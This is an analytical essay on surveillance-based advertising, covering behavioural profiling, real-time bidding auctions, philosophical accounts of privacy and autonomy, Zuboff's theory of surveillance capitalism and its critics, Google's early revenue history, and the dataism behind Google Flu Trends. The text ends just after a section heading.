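# Surveillance-Based Business Models and the Belief That More Data Is Always Better: The Philosophical Critique and the Industry's Answers

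## How personal data earns money, and what philosophers mean by privacy

A surveillance-based business model earns money by recording people's behaviour and using or selling the record. Advertising is the most common form. A company offers a free search engine, social network or news site, records what people do there, and sells advertisers the chance to reach those most likely to respond. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earn most of their revenue this way. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the data trail as the real payment for "free" services, and objects that companies don't tell people that they are collecting the data or what it is worth. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School calls the wider arrangement surveillance capitalism, an economy that turns human experience into data and the data into predictions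 for sale.

Many people are content with the exchange. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) is mostly worried about behavioural targeting in his legal study *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, but grants that advertising pays for translation tools, newspapers, email and video that users would otherwise have to buy, and that many users prefer targeted advertisements to random ones.

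### Building a profile

Behavioural advertising uses a record of what a person has done, often across many sites and apps. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of someone who often visits websites about cars and football and is labelled a male sports enthusiast. When he books a flight to Amsterdam, he sees an advertisement for tickets to see Ajax, the local club. Contextual advertising would place the same advertisement beside an article about Ajax, based on the subject of the page and without a stored record of the reader.

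To build a record of this kind, a company must be able to recognise the same person from one visit to the next. A login is the easiest way, since an account ties together everything its owner does on a phone, a laptop and a television. Without a login, companies rely on cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser and reads back later. An advertising company whose code runs on thousands of sites can set its own "third-party" cookie and recognise the browser on every one of them. Phones carry an advertising identifier, a string of characters that the operating system assigns and apps can read. Some companies also use fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its particular mix of settings and hardware.

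Companies can also buy personal data from data brokers, which gather and sell data about people who are not their customers. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's December 2024 complaint *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc.*, the broker Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already matched to advertising identifiers, along with location records and the names of the apps that had supplied them. Most of the people in its files had never heard of the company. Mobilewalla sorted devices into "audience segments" for clients, including standard segments such as "Music Lovers" and custom ones, such as a segment of pregnant women and young mothers.

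### What a prediction is worth

Suppose a platform has one advertising space to fill, and advertisers pay only when someone clicks. A bicycle shop bids $1 per click and an insurer bids $2. From past behaviour the platform predicts that 3% of viewers will click on the bicycles and 1% on the insurance. Its expected income from showing an advertisement once is the bid multiplied by the chance of a click:

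- bicycle shop: $1 × 0.03 = 3 cents
- insurer: $2 × 0.01 = 2 cents

Over a thousand showings, the bicycles bring in $30 and the insurance $20, so the lower bid wins. Google's actual formula uses more than the bid and the expected click rate. *About Ad Rank* also lists the quality of the page behind the advertisement, minimum thresholds, the search terms, and the searcher's location, device and "other user signals and attributes". The principle still holds, and Google tells advertisers that a relevant advertisement can take a higher position than a rival with a higher bid.

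Personal data is useful here because the 3% click rate is only an average. Suppose half of the thousand viewers are cyclists, who click on the bicycle ad 5.5% of the time, while the other half click on it 0.5% of the time. Both groups click on the insurer's ad 1% of the time.

| Viewers | Bicycle shop, per showing | Insurer, per showing | Better choice | Income from 500 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
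| 500 cyclists | 5.5 cents | 2 cents | Bicycles | $27.50 |
| 500 others | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | Insurance | $10.00 |

A platform that cannot tell the groups apart shows everyone bicycles and earns $30. A platform that can tell them apart earns $37.50, a quarter more, from the same visitors and bids. Knowing who cycles is therefore worth $7.50. Any further fact that separates likely from unlikely clickers may add to that, which is why firms keep collecting data. But a fact that never changes which advertisement wins adds nothing in this example, and more and more facts will be of that kind as a profile fills up.

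The example assumes the winner pays its full bid, but Google says advertisers often pay less than their maximum. Suppose the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. With just these two bidders, the platform would earn less after separating the groups ($12.50) than before ($20), because the insurer would face hardly any competition for the people who do not cycle. The advertisers would keep the gain. The platform would get it only if several bicycle shops competed for the same cyclists, so the seller of a well-described audience has good reason to offer it to as many buyers as possible.

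### The auction behind a web page

Google can run the ad auction on its search page with its own data. Newspapers and weather apps usually know much less about their visitors, and many sell their ad space through real-time bidding, an auction among outside companies that takes place while the page loads. The fullest official description is the *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom.

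When a reader opens the page, the publisher's site collects information about the device, the person and the visit. A supply-side platform, which is software acting for the publisher, offers the ad space on an advertising exchange and sends out this information in a message called a bid request. The request usually contains the device's IP address, cookie and user identifiers, location, language, device make and model, and any audience segment the reader has been assigned to. It may also contain search queries, the previous site visited and mouse movements.

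Demand-side platforms, which buy on behalf of advertisers, receive the request and look for the reader in their own files. Cookie matching helps them by linking the exchange's identifier for the reader to their own. Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* explains that the buyer's system analyses the request, adds further targeting data and submits a price per thousand showings. The buyer can work out that price with the multiplication from the bicycle example. A shop that will pay $1 for a click, and that predicts a 3% chance of one, can offer $30 per thousand; if it recognises a cyclist, it can offer $55. A bidder who knows nothing about the reader has to offer the average. This explains the observation in the ICO's report that more detailed requests bring in more revenue. The highest bidder's advertisement then appears, according to Google, within 100 milliseconds of the start.

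Only one company wins each ad auction, but every company invited to bid receives the person's data. The ICO found that a single website visit could expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) estimated that the industry exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and counted 4,698 companies that Google allowed to receive such data about people in the United States. In the US government's case over Google's advertising technology, Google put the traffic at 55 million bid requests per second.

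The exchanges' rules forbid bidders to keep the data for other uses. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept it anyway, even from auctions it had lost. The company estimated that about 60% of its consumer data came from these auctions between January 2018 and June 2020, a period in which it gathered more than two billion advertising identifiers from all its sources. The FTC later barred the firm from collecting auction data for any purpose other than bidding. This was the first time the agency had treated the practice as unfair in itself.

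Google says that Mobilewalla's conduct breaks the system's rules and that Google's own rules are the strictest in the industry. In AdExchanger's *A Programmatic Kill Switch*, the company says that it does not sell personal data, that it audits its partners, and that its bid requests contain no personally identifiable information or sensitive details such as health, race or precise location. Yet its help page for buyers lists the user's internet address and an encrypted cookie identifier among the data they receive. Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as identifying someone. An encrypted identifier does not reveal a name, but a bidder hardly needs a name to build a profile if the same identifier keeps coming back. The ICO counts data as personal if it identifies someone in combination with other information.

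The two sides also disagree about sensitive subjects. The industry's standard labels for bid requests included "Mental Health" and "Sexual Health". Companies told the ICO that in some cases these labels describe the page, so that advertisers can avoid unsuitable sites. The ICO replied that the published documentation also mentioned targeting, and that once a page's label is attached to a reader's identifier, it reveals something about the reader whatever the advertiser intends. Attaching the label to an identifier therefore turns a contextual signal into a behavioural one.

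A US class action over these auctions ended in March 2026. According to MediaPost's *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval*, Google must offer a setting that removes identifiers and internet addresses from bid requests and blocks cookie matching. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent", partly because users have to switch the setting on themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects most people never to change the setting and notes that it works only for those who are signed in to Google or whose browsers accept third-party cookies. Defaults matter because few people know that the auction exists. In a survey of 2,300 people for the ICO, 63% found it acceptable that advertisements paid for free content, but the figure fell to 36% after real-time bidding was explained to them.

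Brokers such as Mobilewalla sell personal data itself to marketers, political campaigns and governments, so they need no advertising space of their own. Other firms use such data to estimate what each customer will pay and set a personalised price close to that amount.

### Three accounts of privacy

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that privacy matters, but philosophers disagree about what it is. On the access account, a person has privacy to the extent that other people do not in fact know her personal affairs, watch her or overhear her. On the control account, privacy is her control over who does these things. The survey in *The right to privacy unveiled* places Thomas Scanlon and James Rachels in the control camp, and Ruth Gavison and Anita Allen in the access camp. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gavison and Allen as valuing our ability to control others' access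 to us, so the division is not sharp.

The control and access accounts differ in some cases, though. A man who publishes his diary has exercised perfect control over it but has very little privacy left, which is a problem for the control account. On the access account, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor has given up some privacy, but nobody has wronged her, so people who complain about losing privacy must be objecting to more than others having access to their information.

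Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it, and that privacy is intact as long as the information flows according to those norms. A doctor may pass a patient's symptoms to a specialist, but passing them to the patient's employer violates the patient's privacy. Nissenbaum (2007) argues that general theories of privacy are of limited use in the hardest cases, because the practices in question usually bring some benefit too, and the theories then leave the matter to a contest among interested parties. Norms are supposed to supply a standard independent of that contest. But norms change, and after two decades of advertising auctions, a company could argue that sending out personal data is now normal on the web. A defender of the theory has to say which norms deserve respect, presumably by asking what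 purpose the setting serves, such as making people well in the case of medicine.

An ordinary example shows how the three accounts differ. A woman clicks "accept all" to close a banner and reads an article about depression. The site sends out a bid request containing her phone's identifier and the page's address. Several hundred companies receive the request. One of them stores it, but no person ever looks at the record, and the company deletes it a year later.

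If privacy is a matter of what other people know, she kept hers because nobody learned anything, though she did run a risk that someone would. On the control account, the answer depends on whether her click was a real decision. If it was, she used her control. If it was a reflex, she lost control when the data left, since she could neither see where it went nor call it back. Under contextual integrity, she has a complaint whether or not anyone read the row, and probably despite the click, because sending bidders information about what people read about their illnesses violates the norms of both medicine and libraries.

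Much of the dispute between critics and companies depends on these differences. "No human looks at your data" is a good answer on the access account but a weak one on the others. "You agreed" is an answer for those who define privacy as control. In *New book*, a 2024 summary of her *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, Carissa Véliz tries to combine the access and control accounts. She explains the loss of privacy by access and the violation of the right to privacy by control. She holds that the right is to robust privacy, meaning privacy that would survive a change in who holds power or what they want. On her view, the companies may have violated the woman's right to privacy even if she lost none.

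### Autonomy, and the two claims

Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own aims and to act on reasons one would accept as one's own. In a conversation about her book *Prophecy*, Véliz describes it more simply as our ability and right to decide for ourselves (Véliz and Green (2026), in *Prophecy*, a podcast transcript from the University of Oxford). Influence does not in itself threaten autonomy. A cyclist who needs tyres, sees an offer on them and buys them has acted on her own reasons, even if the advertisement helped. The case is different if her profile shows that she spends carelessly late at night and the advertiser sends the offer then.

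Zuiderveen Borgesius lists the fear that personalised advertising will exploit such weaknesses. He adds a less visible harm, that people who suspect someone is recording them may hesitate to look up an illness or read about a political topic. Besides access and control, he counts freedom from unreasonable constraints on shaping one's own identity as a third perspective on privacy, and this perspective is close to autonomy. Democratic self-government depends on citizens exercising the same capacity together, because they have to form views and argue about them before their votes can express anything of their own.

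The surveillance-based business model rests on the claim that collecting data and predicting behaviour are neutral goods. On this view, data records what is there and prediction draws on that record, so more of either brings better knowledge, and any harm comes from misuse. The claim appeals to businesses because, as in the bicycle example, better prediction gives the viewer a more relevant advertisement and the advertiser a more likely customer.

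Véliz argues in *The eye in your pocket* (2026) that devices that track people are artefacts, and that their designers could have chosen otherwise. The Institute for Ethics in AI writes in *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* (2026) that forecasts about people are "rarely neutral descriptions of the future". Véliz's example is a hiring algorithm that rates an applicant as unemployable. If every employer uses much the same algorithm, nobody hires the applicant, and the prediction looks accurate because it caused the outcome it predicted. The example is hypothetical, but the same loop can occur on a smaller scale in advertising, where a person whom the system expects to ignore job advertisements does not see them and so never clicks on one.

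The critics also make a much stronger claim than non-neutrality, that collection and prediction erode autonomy and with it self-government. In a passage from *Prophecy* quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's review, *AI Ethics*, Véliz writes, "There is no democracy without citizens having agency over their own lives." She goes on to say that surveillance and prediction exist to misappropriate that agency. The mechanics of the auction do not establish the critics' claim. The platform in the bicycle example can get clicks by finding people who already want a bicycle or by influencing people who do not. Which of these it mostly does, and how much a prediction can influence anyone, are questions of fact.

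## Google, 2001–2004: user data becomes the basis of advertising

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They distrusted advertising, and an appendix to the paper illustrates why with a search for "cellular phone". The first result was a study of how phones distract drivers. Their ranking method, PageRank, ranked it highly because it treats links between web pages roughly as scholars treat citations. A search engine that took money from phone companies, they wrote, would have difficulty justifying that result to those companies. They expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

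Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage in a search for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. Better results would have made the advertisement unnecessary, and the search engine might have lost the income. Brin and Page concluded that there should be a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

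Brin and Page warned about what a search engine shows people, but they did not object to recording what people search for. Page listed "personal data mining" among his research interests at the end of the same paper. A company could therefore keep its search results unbiased, as they wanted, and still build the business that Zuboff later criticised.

### From licences to advertisements

Google began by licensing its search technology to other websites. Its *Form S-1* (2004), the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, reports losses of $6.1 million in 1999, on revenue of $220,000, and $14.7 million in 2000. At the end of 2000 it had $19.1 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover a little over a year of losses at that rate. Internet share prices had begun to collapse that spring, and investors no longer wanted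 to wait for companies to find a source of income. In Zuboff's history, this pressure from venture capitalists pushed Google into exploiting its users' data.

The dates fit her account only partly. Google introduced its first advertising programme in the first quarter of 2000, when the crash had barely started. Page and Brin recall in their 2004 letter to shareholders that their investors "were patient", though the letter was meant to attract new investors. The founders had given up on the academic ideal before the crash, which probably made Google expand its advertising faster.

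Under the first programme, sales staff sold text advertisements matched to search queries, and advertisers paid each time Google displayed them. Google launched AdWords, a self-service version, at the end of 2000. In early 2002 it changed AdWords so that advertisers paid only when someone clicked. After that, Google earned nothing from a space if nobody clicked the advertisement in it, as in the bicycle example, so it had a direct financial interest in predicting clicks.

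| Year | Net revenue | Advertising revenue | Advertising share | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $86.4m | $66.9m | 77% | $7.0m |
| 2002 | $347.8m | $319.3m | 92% | $99.7m |
| 2003 | $961.9m | $916.6m | 95% | $105.6m |

Advertising accounted for 97% of revenue growth between 2001 and 2003. Google attributed the growth mainly to increases in paid clicks and advertisements shown, and less to changes in its fees. Hicks (2005), in *Google Profit Soars on Ad Sales*, reported revenue of $3.19 billion for 2004, a broader measure than the net figures in the table.

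In the shareholders' letter, Page and Brin answered their own earlier warning. They wrote that Google accepted no payment for its search results, labelled its advertisements clearly and kept the two apart, as a newspaper does. Advertising, they argued, let Google offer most services free and in 97 languages, and its AdSense programme, which places advertisements on other people's websites, supported authors who could not otherwise publish. Refusing payment for results is a good answer to the phone example, since no phone company could pay to remove the driving study, but a weaker answer to the airline example, because a search engine can profit from a poor result without being paid for it. Still, licensing could hardly have funded Google as it then was, since it brought in $45.3 million in 2003, about half of what the company spent on research and development alone.

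### Queries, clicks and profiles

Most of the revenue in these figures did not depend on personal profiles. To show an advertisement for tyres beside the results for "bicycle tyres", which is contextual advertising, Google needs to know only what the person has just typed. To choose between two tyre shops, it helps to know how often people have clicked on each shop's advertisement before. This requires a pooled record of behaviour, but not the identity of anyone who clicked. A personal profile lets a company choose advertisements for someone even when she is looking for something else. In the 2004 filing, Google describes matching advertisements to queries and pages, and mentions removing those that few people clicked on.

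Google was already planning to use profiles, however. On 31 December 2003, four months before the filing, it applied for the patent *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2006). The method builds a profile from some initial information about a user and from further information that the system infers. Suppose that a woman gives her age when she registers for a service but never mentions children. If she visits pages that are popular mainly with parents, the system could infer that she has a child, and a pushchair company could then advertise to her while she is searching for a hotel. Withholding the fact would not have protected her. Zuboff takes the patent as evidence that Google had begun to treat its users' records as a resource for purposes that the users had not chosen.

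A company may patent methods it does not use. As late as August 2007, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Excited For Behavioral Ad Targeting* (2007) reported that Google could personalise advertisements using previous searches but did not want to go further for the time being. Susan Wojcicki, then a Google vice president responsible for advertising products, said the most relevant information was what the person was trying to do at that moment.

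Google was not the first to think of targeting internet users by interest. Another inventor had applied in 1999 for a patent on monitoring users for that purpose, *Method and system for generating and using a computer user's personal interest profile*. The trade publication ClickZ considered Google late, because specialists such as Revenue Science and TACODA had been selling behavioural targeting for several years. Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism began at Google is therefore more convincing about scale and profit than about invention. Judging by its own filing, Google made its money in 2001–2004 mainly from queries and clicks.

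### Zuboff's argument, step by step

Zuboff developed her theory in articles from 2013 onwards and published it in full in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Rob Lucas carefully reconstructs it in *The Surveillance Business*, a critical essay in the *New Left Review*.

Zuboff argues that companies treat human experience as free raw material, much as settlers once claimed land that they said belonged to nobody. When people search, hesitate, misspell words or change their minds, companies record this as data. She borrows the idea of a "fictitious commodity" from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who used it for things that markets treat as products although nobody made them for sale. Polanyi's examples were land, labour and money, and Zuboff adds behavioural data.

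Zuboff does not object to every use of user data. She argues that in its first years Google used the data to improve search, so people got better results in return. When someone misspelled a query and then corrected it, for instance, the search engine could learn the spelling. Zuboff calls this use of data to improve the service the "behavioural value reinvestment cycle". Behavioural surplus is the data a company collects beyond what the service needs, and Google began to use it for advertising after the dot-com crash.

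Google then turned the surplus into what Zuboff calls prediction products, estimates of what people will do next, and sold them to advertisers. In her view, the advertisers are the customers and the users supply the data. The 3% chance of a click in the bicycle example is a simple prediction product.

In the last step, companies that sell predictions compete to make better ones, so they collect more data and then more varied data, from homes, cars and bodies as well as web pages. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. One of Zuboff's examples is the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, which sent players to businesses that had paid for visitors. She calls the resulting power "instrumentarian". It steers people without violence, and she thinks it threatens their "right to the future tense", their freedom to decide what they will do.

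Lucas accepts that the term surveillance capitalism identifies something real, but he doubts the idea of a surplus. Using data does not use it up, so no portion is left over once a company has used enough. Google can learn from a single click on the third search result that the first two were poor, and use the same click to help predict which advertisements will attract similar searchers. It therefore makes little sense to call part of the click surplus. Lucas also doubts that companies steal behaviour by recording it, because the person who searched still has everything she had before.

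I think — to put it in the critics' terms — the distinction can survive as one between purposes.

 

A user types a query to get search results, and using that query to sell advertisers access to the user is a different purpose, however much data is involved. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity supports this objection without requiring a claim of theft. The objection is more modest than Zuboff's because it concerns how the data is used and leaves open whether anyone took property.

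Lucas's objection to the last step is economic. People have limited money, so a sale that a platform guaranteed to one advertiser would often be a sale lost to another. Platforms do better by predicting just well enough to keep many companies paying. The bicycle example supports this, because the platform earned less from a well-described audience when only one shop wanted it. Whether companies can shape behaviour as Zuboff fears is a separate question, and Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions is more relevant to it.

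### "Data exhaust" and the claim that nobody chose

Engineers and businesspeople have often called the traces that people leave online "data exhaust". Zuboff objects to the phrase. Exhaust is waste, so a company that collects it seems to take nothing from anyone and may even seem thrifty.

The comparison holds for only a small part of what happens. When someone searches, Google's computers have to receive the query and an internet address to send the results to. Keeping the record afterwards, linking it to earlier searches from the same browser, and using it to choose advertisements are separate decisions, and engineers have to write and maintain software for each. A defender can reply that companies need logs for security and for fixing faults, and that it would be foolish to leave useful records idle once they exist. But these are reasons for choosing to keep and use the records, which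 implies that the company had a choice.

Zuboff likewise argues that particular people invented surveillance capitalism in particular circumstances, and that digital technology did not require it. Google's history supports this claim. The company first licensed its technology, then sold advertisements based on search queries, and in 2007 was still publicly reluctant to go much further.

Véliz makes the argument more general by pointing out that tracking devices such as smartphones are artefacts, which people make for a purpose, unlike strawberries or lakes. She argues that most gadgets, apps and platforms are made partly for surveillance and prediction, that surveillance serves prediction, and that both lead to social control.

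People design these devices, so technology did not make the choice. That does not show that the alternatives would have been affordable or that the designers foresaw the results, and Véliz accepts that the internet's early designers could hardly have imagined its present reach. The comparison with pillows is also a little too simple for Google. Its founders built a search engine to find pages, and the company later found a second purpose for the records. Zuboff's history explains this change better than an account that assumes the purpose was there from the start.

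In her chapter *The Surveillance Delusion*, Véliz also offers an explanation of why people accept data collection so easily. Nigel Warburton explains the delusion in the newspaper column *Everyday philosophy* by admitting that he shares it. He likes his film recommendations and his maps, nothing terrible has happened to him, and giving up his data seems a minor sacrifice. Véliz replies that the collection also puts democratic freedom at risk, and that most of the benefits do not require so much data.

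The second part of Véliz's reply is a factual claim that one can check service by service. A map service needs a driver's current location, and the locations of many phones to detect a traffic jam, but it does not need a record of where the driver was last March. Search advertising strongly supports Véliz's claim, because Google earned $916.6 million in 2003 largely by matching advertisements to queries and pages. Newspapers are a harder case, because people reading an election report have not typed in anything they want to buy.

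### Is surveillance the right target?

The writer Evgeny Morozov, who reviewed Zuboff's book for *The Baffler* in 2019, agrees that she explains thoroughly why companies funded by advertising want ever more data. But he complains that she leaves out capitalism, because she does not say how companies in the digital economy generally produce value. Without that, he argues, readers cannot judge her view that surveillance capitalism is the worst kind of information capitalism.

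According to *Capitalism's new clothes* (2021), cristobalrn's detailed Spanish summary of Morozov's review, Morozov traces the gap to the business historian Alfred Chandler, who explained economic change by studying how firms adapt. In this account, Zuboff likewise compares Google's invention of surveillance capitalism with General Motors' invention of managerial capitalism, and neglects power relations and rival theories such as "platform capitalism".

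Morozov tests Zuboff's view with an example from healthcare. Apple might offer an expensive system that keeps data secure, and Google a free one that leaks it. Zuboff's theory gives a reason to prefer Apple's, but it barely addresses patients who cannot afford it. Money also steers people. Someone who takes a night shift because the rent is due has changed her behaviour under pressure, without anyone using her data. If only steering by data is wrong, Morozov says, Zuboff's real target is "surveillance dataism".

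Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a new economic order and the dominant form of capitalism, so she cannot fairly reply that a critic of one business model needs no theory of the whole economy. Lucas points out that Google and Facebook earn nearly all their money from advertising, which other companies pay for out of their own income. The advertising business can therefore grow only as far as the rest of the economy allows. These objections weaken Zuboff's largest historical claims but leave her description of Google's business mostly intact.

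Nikhil Venkatesh (2021), in *Surveillance capitalism*, tries to supply the missing theory from Marx. He argues that these companies have much the same relationship to their users as industrial capitalists had to workers, and that alienation, exploitation and accumulation reappear in new forms. Zuboff compares the exchange between users and companies to robbery or to the gathering of raw materials, while Venkatesh calls it a voluntary sale.

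Even if users sell their data to the companies, the companies can still exploit them in Marx's sense. Marx's worker freely agrees to a wage, but her employer still exploits her, because she has no factory of her own and has to sell her labour to someone. Similarly, a user may get a search engine that she values and still have no say over the terms. Treating the data as sold rather than stolen also changes the remedy, from getting the data back to bargaining together for better terms. But a seller usually knows that she is selling, and a person who looked something up on Google in 2003 saw no offer and no price, so the idea of a sale fits her less well than it fits someone who answers a consent banner today.

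Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks Zuboff has misidentified the cause. Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, summarizes Doctorow's rebuttal as saying that the problem is monopoly, not surveillance. Doctorow also thinks Zuboff believes advertising companies' sales claims. A company that sells targeted advertising has an incentive to exaggerate how well it can predict and influence people, so its claims are poor evidence that it can.

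The objection about sales talk weakens Zuboff's last step, from prediction to control. It weakens the earlier steps much less, because a company that collects intimate data takes away people's privacy even if the predictions it sells are bad. The 2004 filing is a problem for Doctorow's argument about monopoly. In it, Google told investors that it faced "formidable competition in every aspect" of its business, above all from Yahoo and Microsoft. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a document, but Yahoo was a real rival and had bought an advertising business that competed directly with Google's. Google therefore turned to advertising while it still had to compete for users, so monopoly cannot have been the original cause.

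Zuboff responds to proposals to break up the companies by arguing that ten surveillance capitalists would be no better than two. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agrees with both sides. He thinks surveillance capitalism is incompatible with a free society even without monopolies, and that tolerating monopolies also does great damage. The broker Mobilewalla supports his position, since it was not a monopoly but could gather so much data partly because a few large exchanges sent out data about almost everyone.

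### How far the model has spread

The best long-run figures on web tracking come from *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (Bonfils, 2025), which covers Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft from May 2017 to March 2025. Its data come from WhoTracks.Me, a database built from the browsing of people who have installed the privacy tool Ghostery and agreed to share what it detects. The database records when a page sends requests to another company's servers.

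On average over the period, Google's trackers were present on 78% of page loads and 98% of the sites in the database. Facebook's were on 21% of page loads and 54% of sites, and Amazon's on 17% and 50%. Microsoft's were noticeably less common, and Apple tracked the least on the web. Bonfils hypothesizes that Apple collects its data elsewhere, for example through its App Store.

These figures call for some caution. Ghostery's users are not typical, and in March 2025 its database ranked a marketplace for freelance work above Google as the most popular site in the world. The database also leaves out sites without trackers, which raises the percentages. Kaspersky Lab, which makes antivirus software, had the second-widest presence across sites, at 62%, so the measure evidently picks up more than advertising. These problems are unlikely to overturn Google's very large lead.

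Bonfils also compared the reach of the trackers with advertising revenue for Google, Facebook and Amazon, and saw no correlation in the graphs. Google's reach grew until 2020 and then declined, while its advertising revenue kept rising. He suggests that the company may have gathered a "critical mass" of data and learned to earn more from it. That is possible, but he does not test the simpler explanation that Google sells much of its advertising on its own pages, where it knows what people type into the search box without needing trackers on other sites. Those pages accounted for 84% of its advertising revenue in 2003.

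## Google Flu Trends: the claim that enough data makes theory unnecessary

Google's success in advertising persuaded many people that data could do for science and government what it had done for selling. People who hold this belief, known as dataism, think that organisations can and should turn human life into data, and that more data brings better knowledge and decisions. The essayist Miriam Rasch, who criticises dataism, defines it in *Dataism and its limits* as a belief in data's capacity to "provide exhaustive knowledge and control the world". For several years, dataists' favourite example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States from people's Google searches.

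### The case for letting the data speak

Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, stated the belief most boldly in *The End of Theory* (2008). He started from Google's methods. Google did not need to know why one web page was better than another, because counting the links to each was good enough. It also matched advertisements to pages without any theory of either. Anderson thought science could now work the same way. Scientists had always proposed a model and then tested it, since a correlation might be a coincidence, but he thought enormous datasets let them skip the model. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

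Anderson's best example from science was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA in samples of seawater and discovered thousands of unknown species. Anderson admitted that Venter could say almost nothing about how these species looked or lived. Venter also needed some theory to discover them, because an unfamiliar stretch of DNA is evidence of a new species only if one already believes that species differ in their DNA.

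Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig called the statement silly and denied making it. He also reported that Anderson, when asked about the article, told him, "I was going for a reaction." Judging the pro-data view by its most famous statement would therefore be unfair.

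Norvig's own version is more careful. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira begin with the difficulty of describing human behaviour in neat equations. Even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They argue that simple methods with a lot of text do better than elaborate methods with less. In Pereira's (2009) summary, researchers should stop trying to write elegant theories and "embrace complexity".

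This advice still requires theory, but data takes over part of the work that experts used to do. In Norvig's example, engineers can build a spelling corrector from data instead of from linguists' rules, but they still have to assume, for instance, that people make small slips more often than large ones. Even someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times and uses the result to predict the next toss assumes that the future will resemble the past. The language models behind today's chatbots, which learned from vast amounts of text instead of a written grammar, have largely proved the three researchers right about language.

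Other writers took the idea beyond engineering. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued in their 2013 book *Big Data* that the size of a dataset can make up for its messiness, and that it is often enough to know what is happening without knowing why. The same year, the newspaper columnist David Brooks called what he saw as the rising philosophy of the day "data-ism", though he had doubts about it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later described dataism as close to a religion that values everything by its contribution to data processing.

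There is a serious argument for dataism, which is that people judge badly from memory. Doctors remember unusual patients, and managers prefer applicants who resemble them. A record of what thousands of people did can correct both. Anyone who rejects dataism altogether has to explain why a doctor's impression should count for more than the record.

### Why data are never raw

The Dutch media scholar José van Dijck answered the enthusiasts in *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance* (2014). She thinks dataism needs two separate things, a belief that numbers about people are objective and trust in the institutions that hold those numbers.

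Van Dijck disputes the first belief, arguing that platforms and analysts shape data rather than simply find them. Platforms design the buttons that people press and keep adjusting the algorithms behind them, and analysts bring their own questions. One of her examples is a study of people who had searched for "home mortgage". They were looking up insurance and taxes six weeks later, furniture after three months, and swimming pools and patios after six months. Van Dijck points out that the researchers were implicitly asking what new homeowners buy, even though the pattern seems to emerge by itself. Someone worried about debt could have searched the same records for signs that people were struggling with their repayments.

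Her second criticism is about power. When public agencies and academics adopt a commercial platform as their standard measure of society, they give the company control over how the data are collected and interpreted. The public then has to trust the company as it would a statistics office.

The first criticism does not settle much by itself. A thermometer is also a designed object, but people reasonably rely on it because anyone can check one thermometer against another. So the important question about a platform's data is whether outsiders can check them, as Flu Trends shows.

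### How Flu Trends worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gathers doctors' reports on the share of visits that involve flu-like symptoms and publishes them one to two weeks later. Five researchers at Google and one at the CDC thought that web searches could fill the gap, since people often look up their symptoms before or instead of seeing a doctor. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) explains how they chose the searches.

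They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008 and counted how often people had made each one, week by week and state by state. They divided each count by all the searches in that place and week, so that general growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic. Then they fitted a simple equation:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms, and Q is the share of searches that concern flu. The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, which for P are P/(1 − P). The researchers estimated the two β terms from past data, and ε is the variation that the equation doesn't explain.

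Nobody told the system which searches concerned flu. The researchers built a separate model for each of the 50 million queries in each of the CDC's nine regions, 450 million models in all. They fitted each model on three quarters of the available weeks and checked it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had used every quarter as the check. Rajan Patel, one of the team, defended the procedure in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*, saying they could have missed some terms if they had simply guessed the likely ones.

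The team ranked the queries by how well they matched and added them to the model one at a time. The fit was best with the top 45, all of which had a plausible connection with flu. It dropped sharply when the team added number 81, "oscar nominations". The final model used 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. On 42 later weeks that the team had held back, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The estimates were available within about a day.

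Ginsberg and colleagues were more cautious than many of their admirers. They wrote that the system was not a replacement for traditional flu surveillance, and warned that panic among healthy people could push its estimates up and that a drug recall might cause a false alarm.

### Why it overestimated flu

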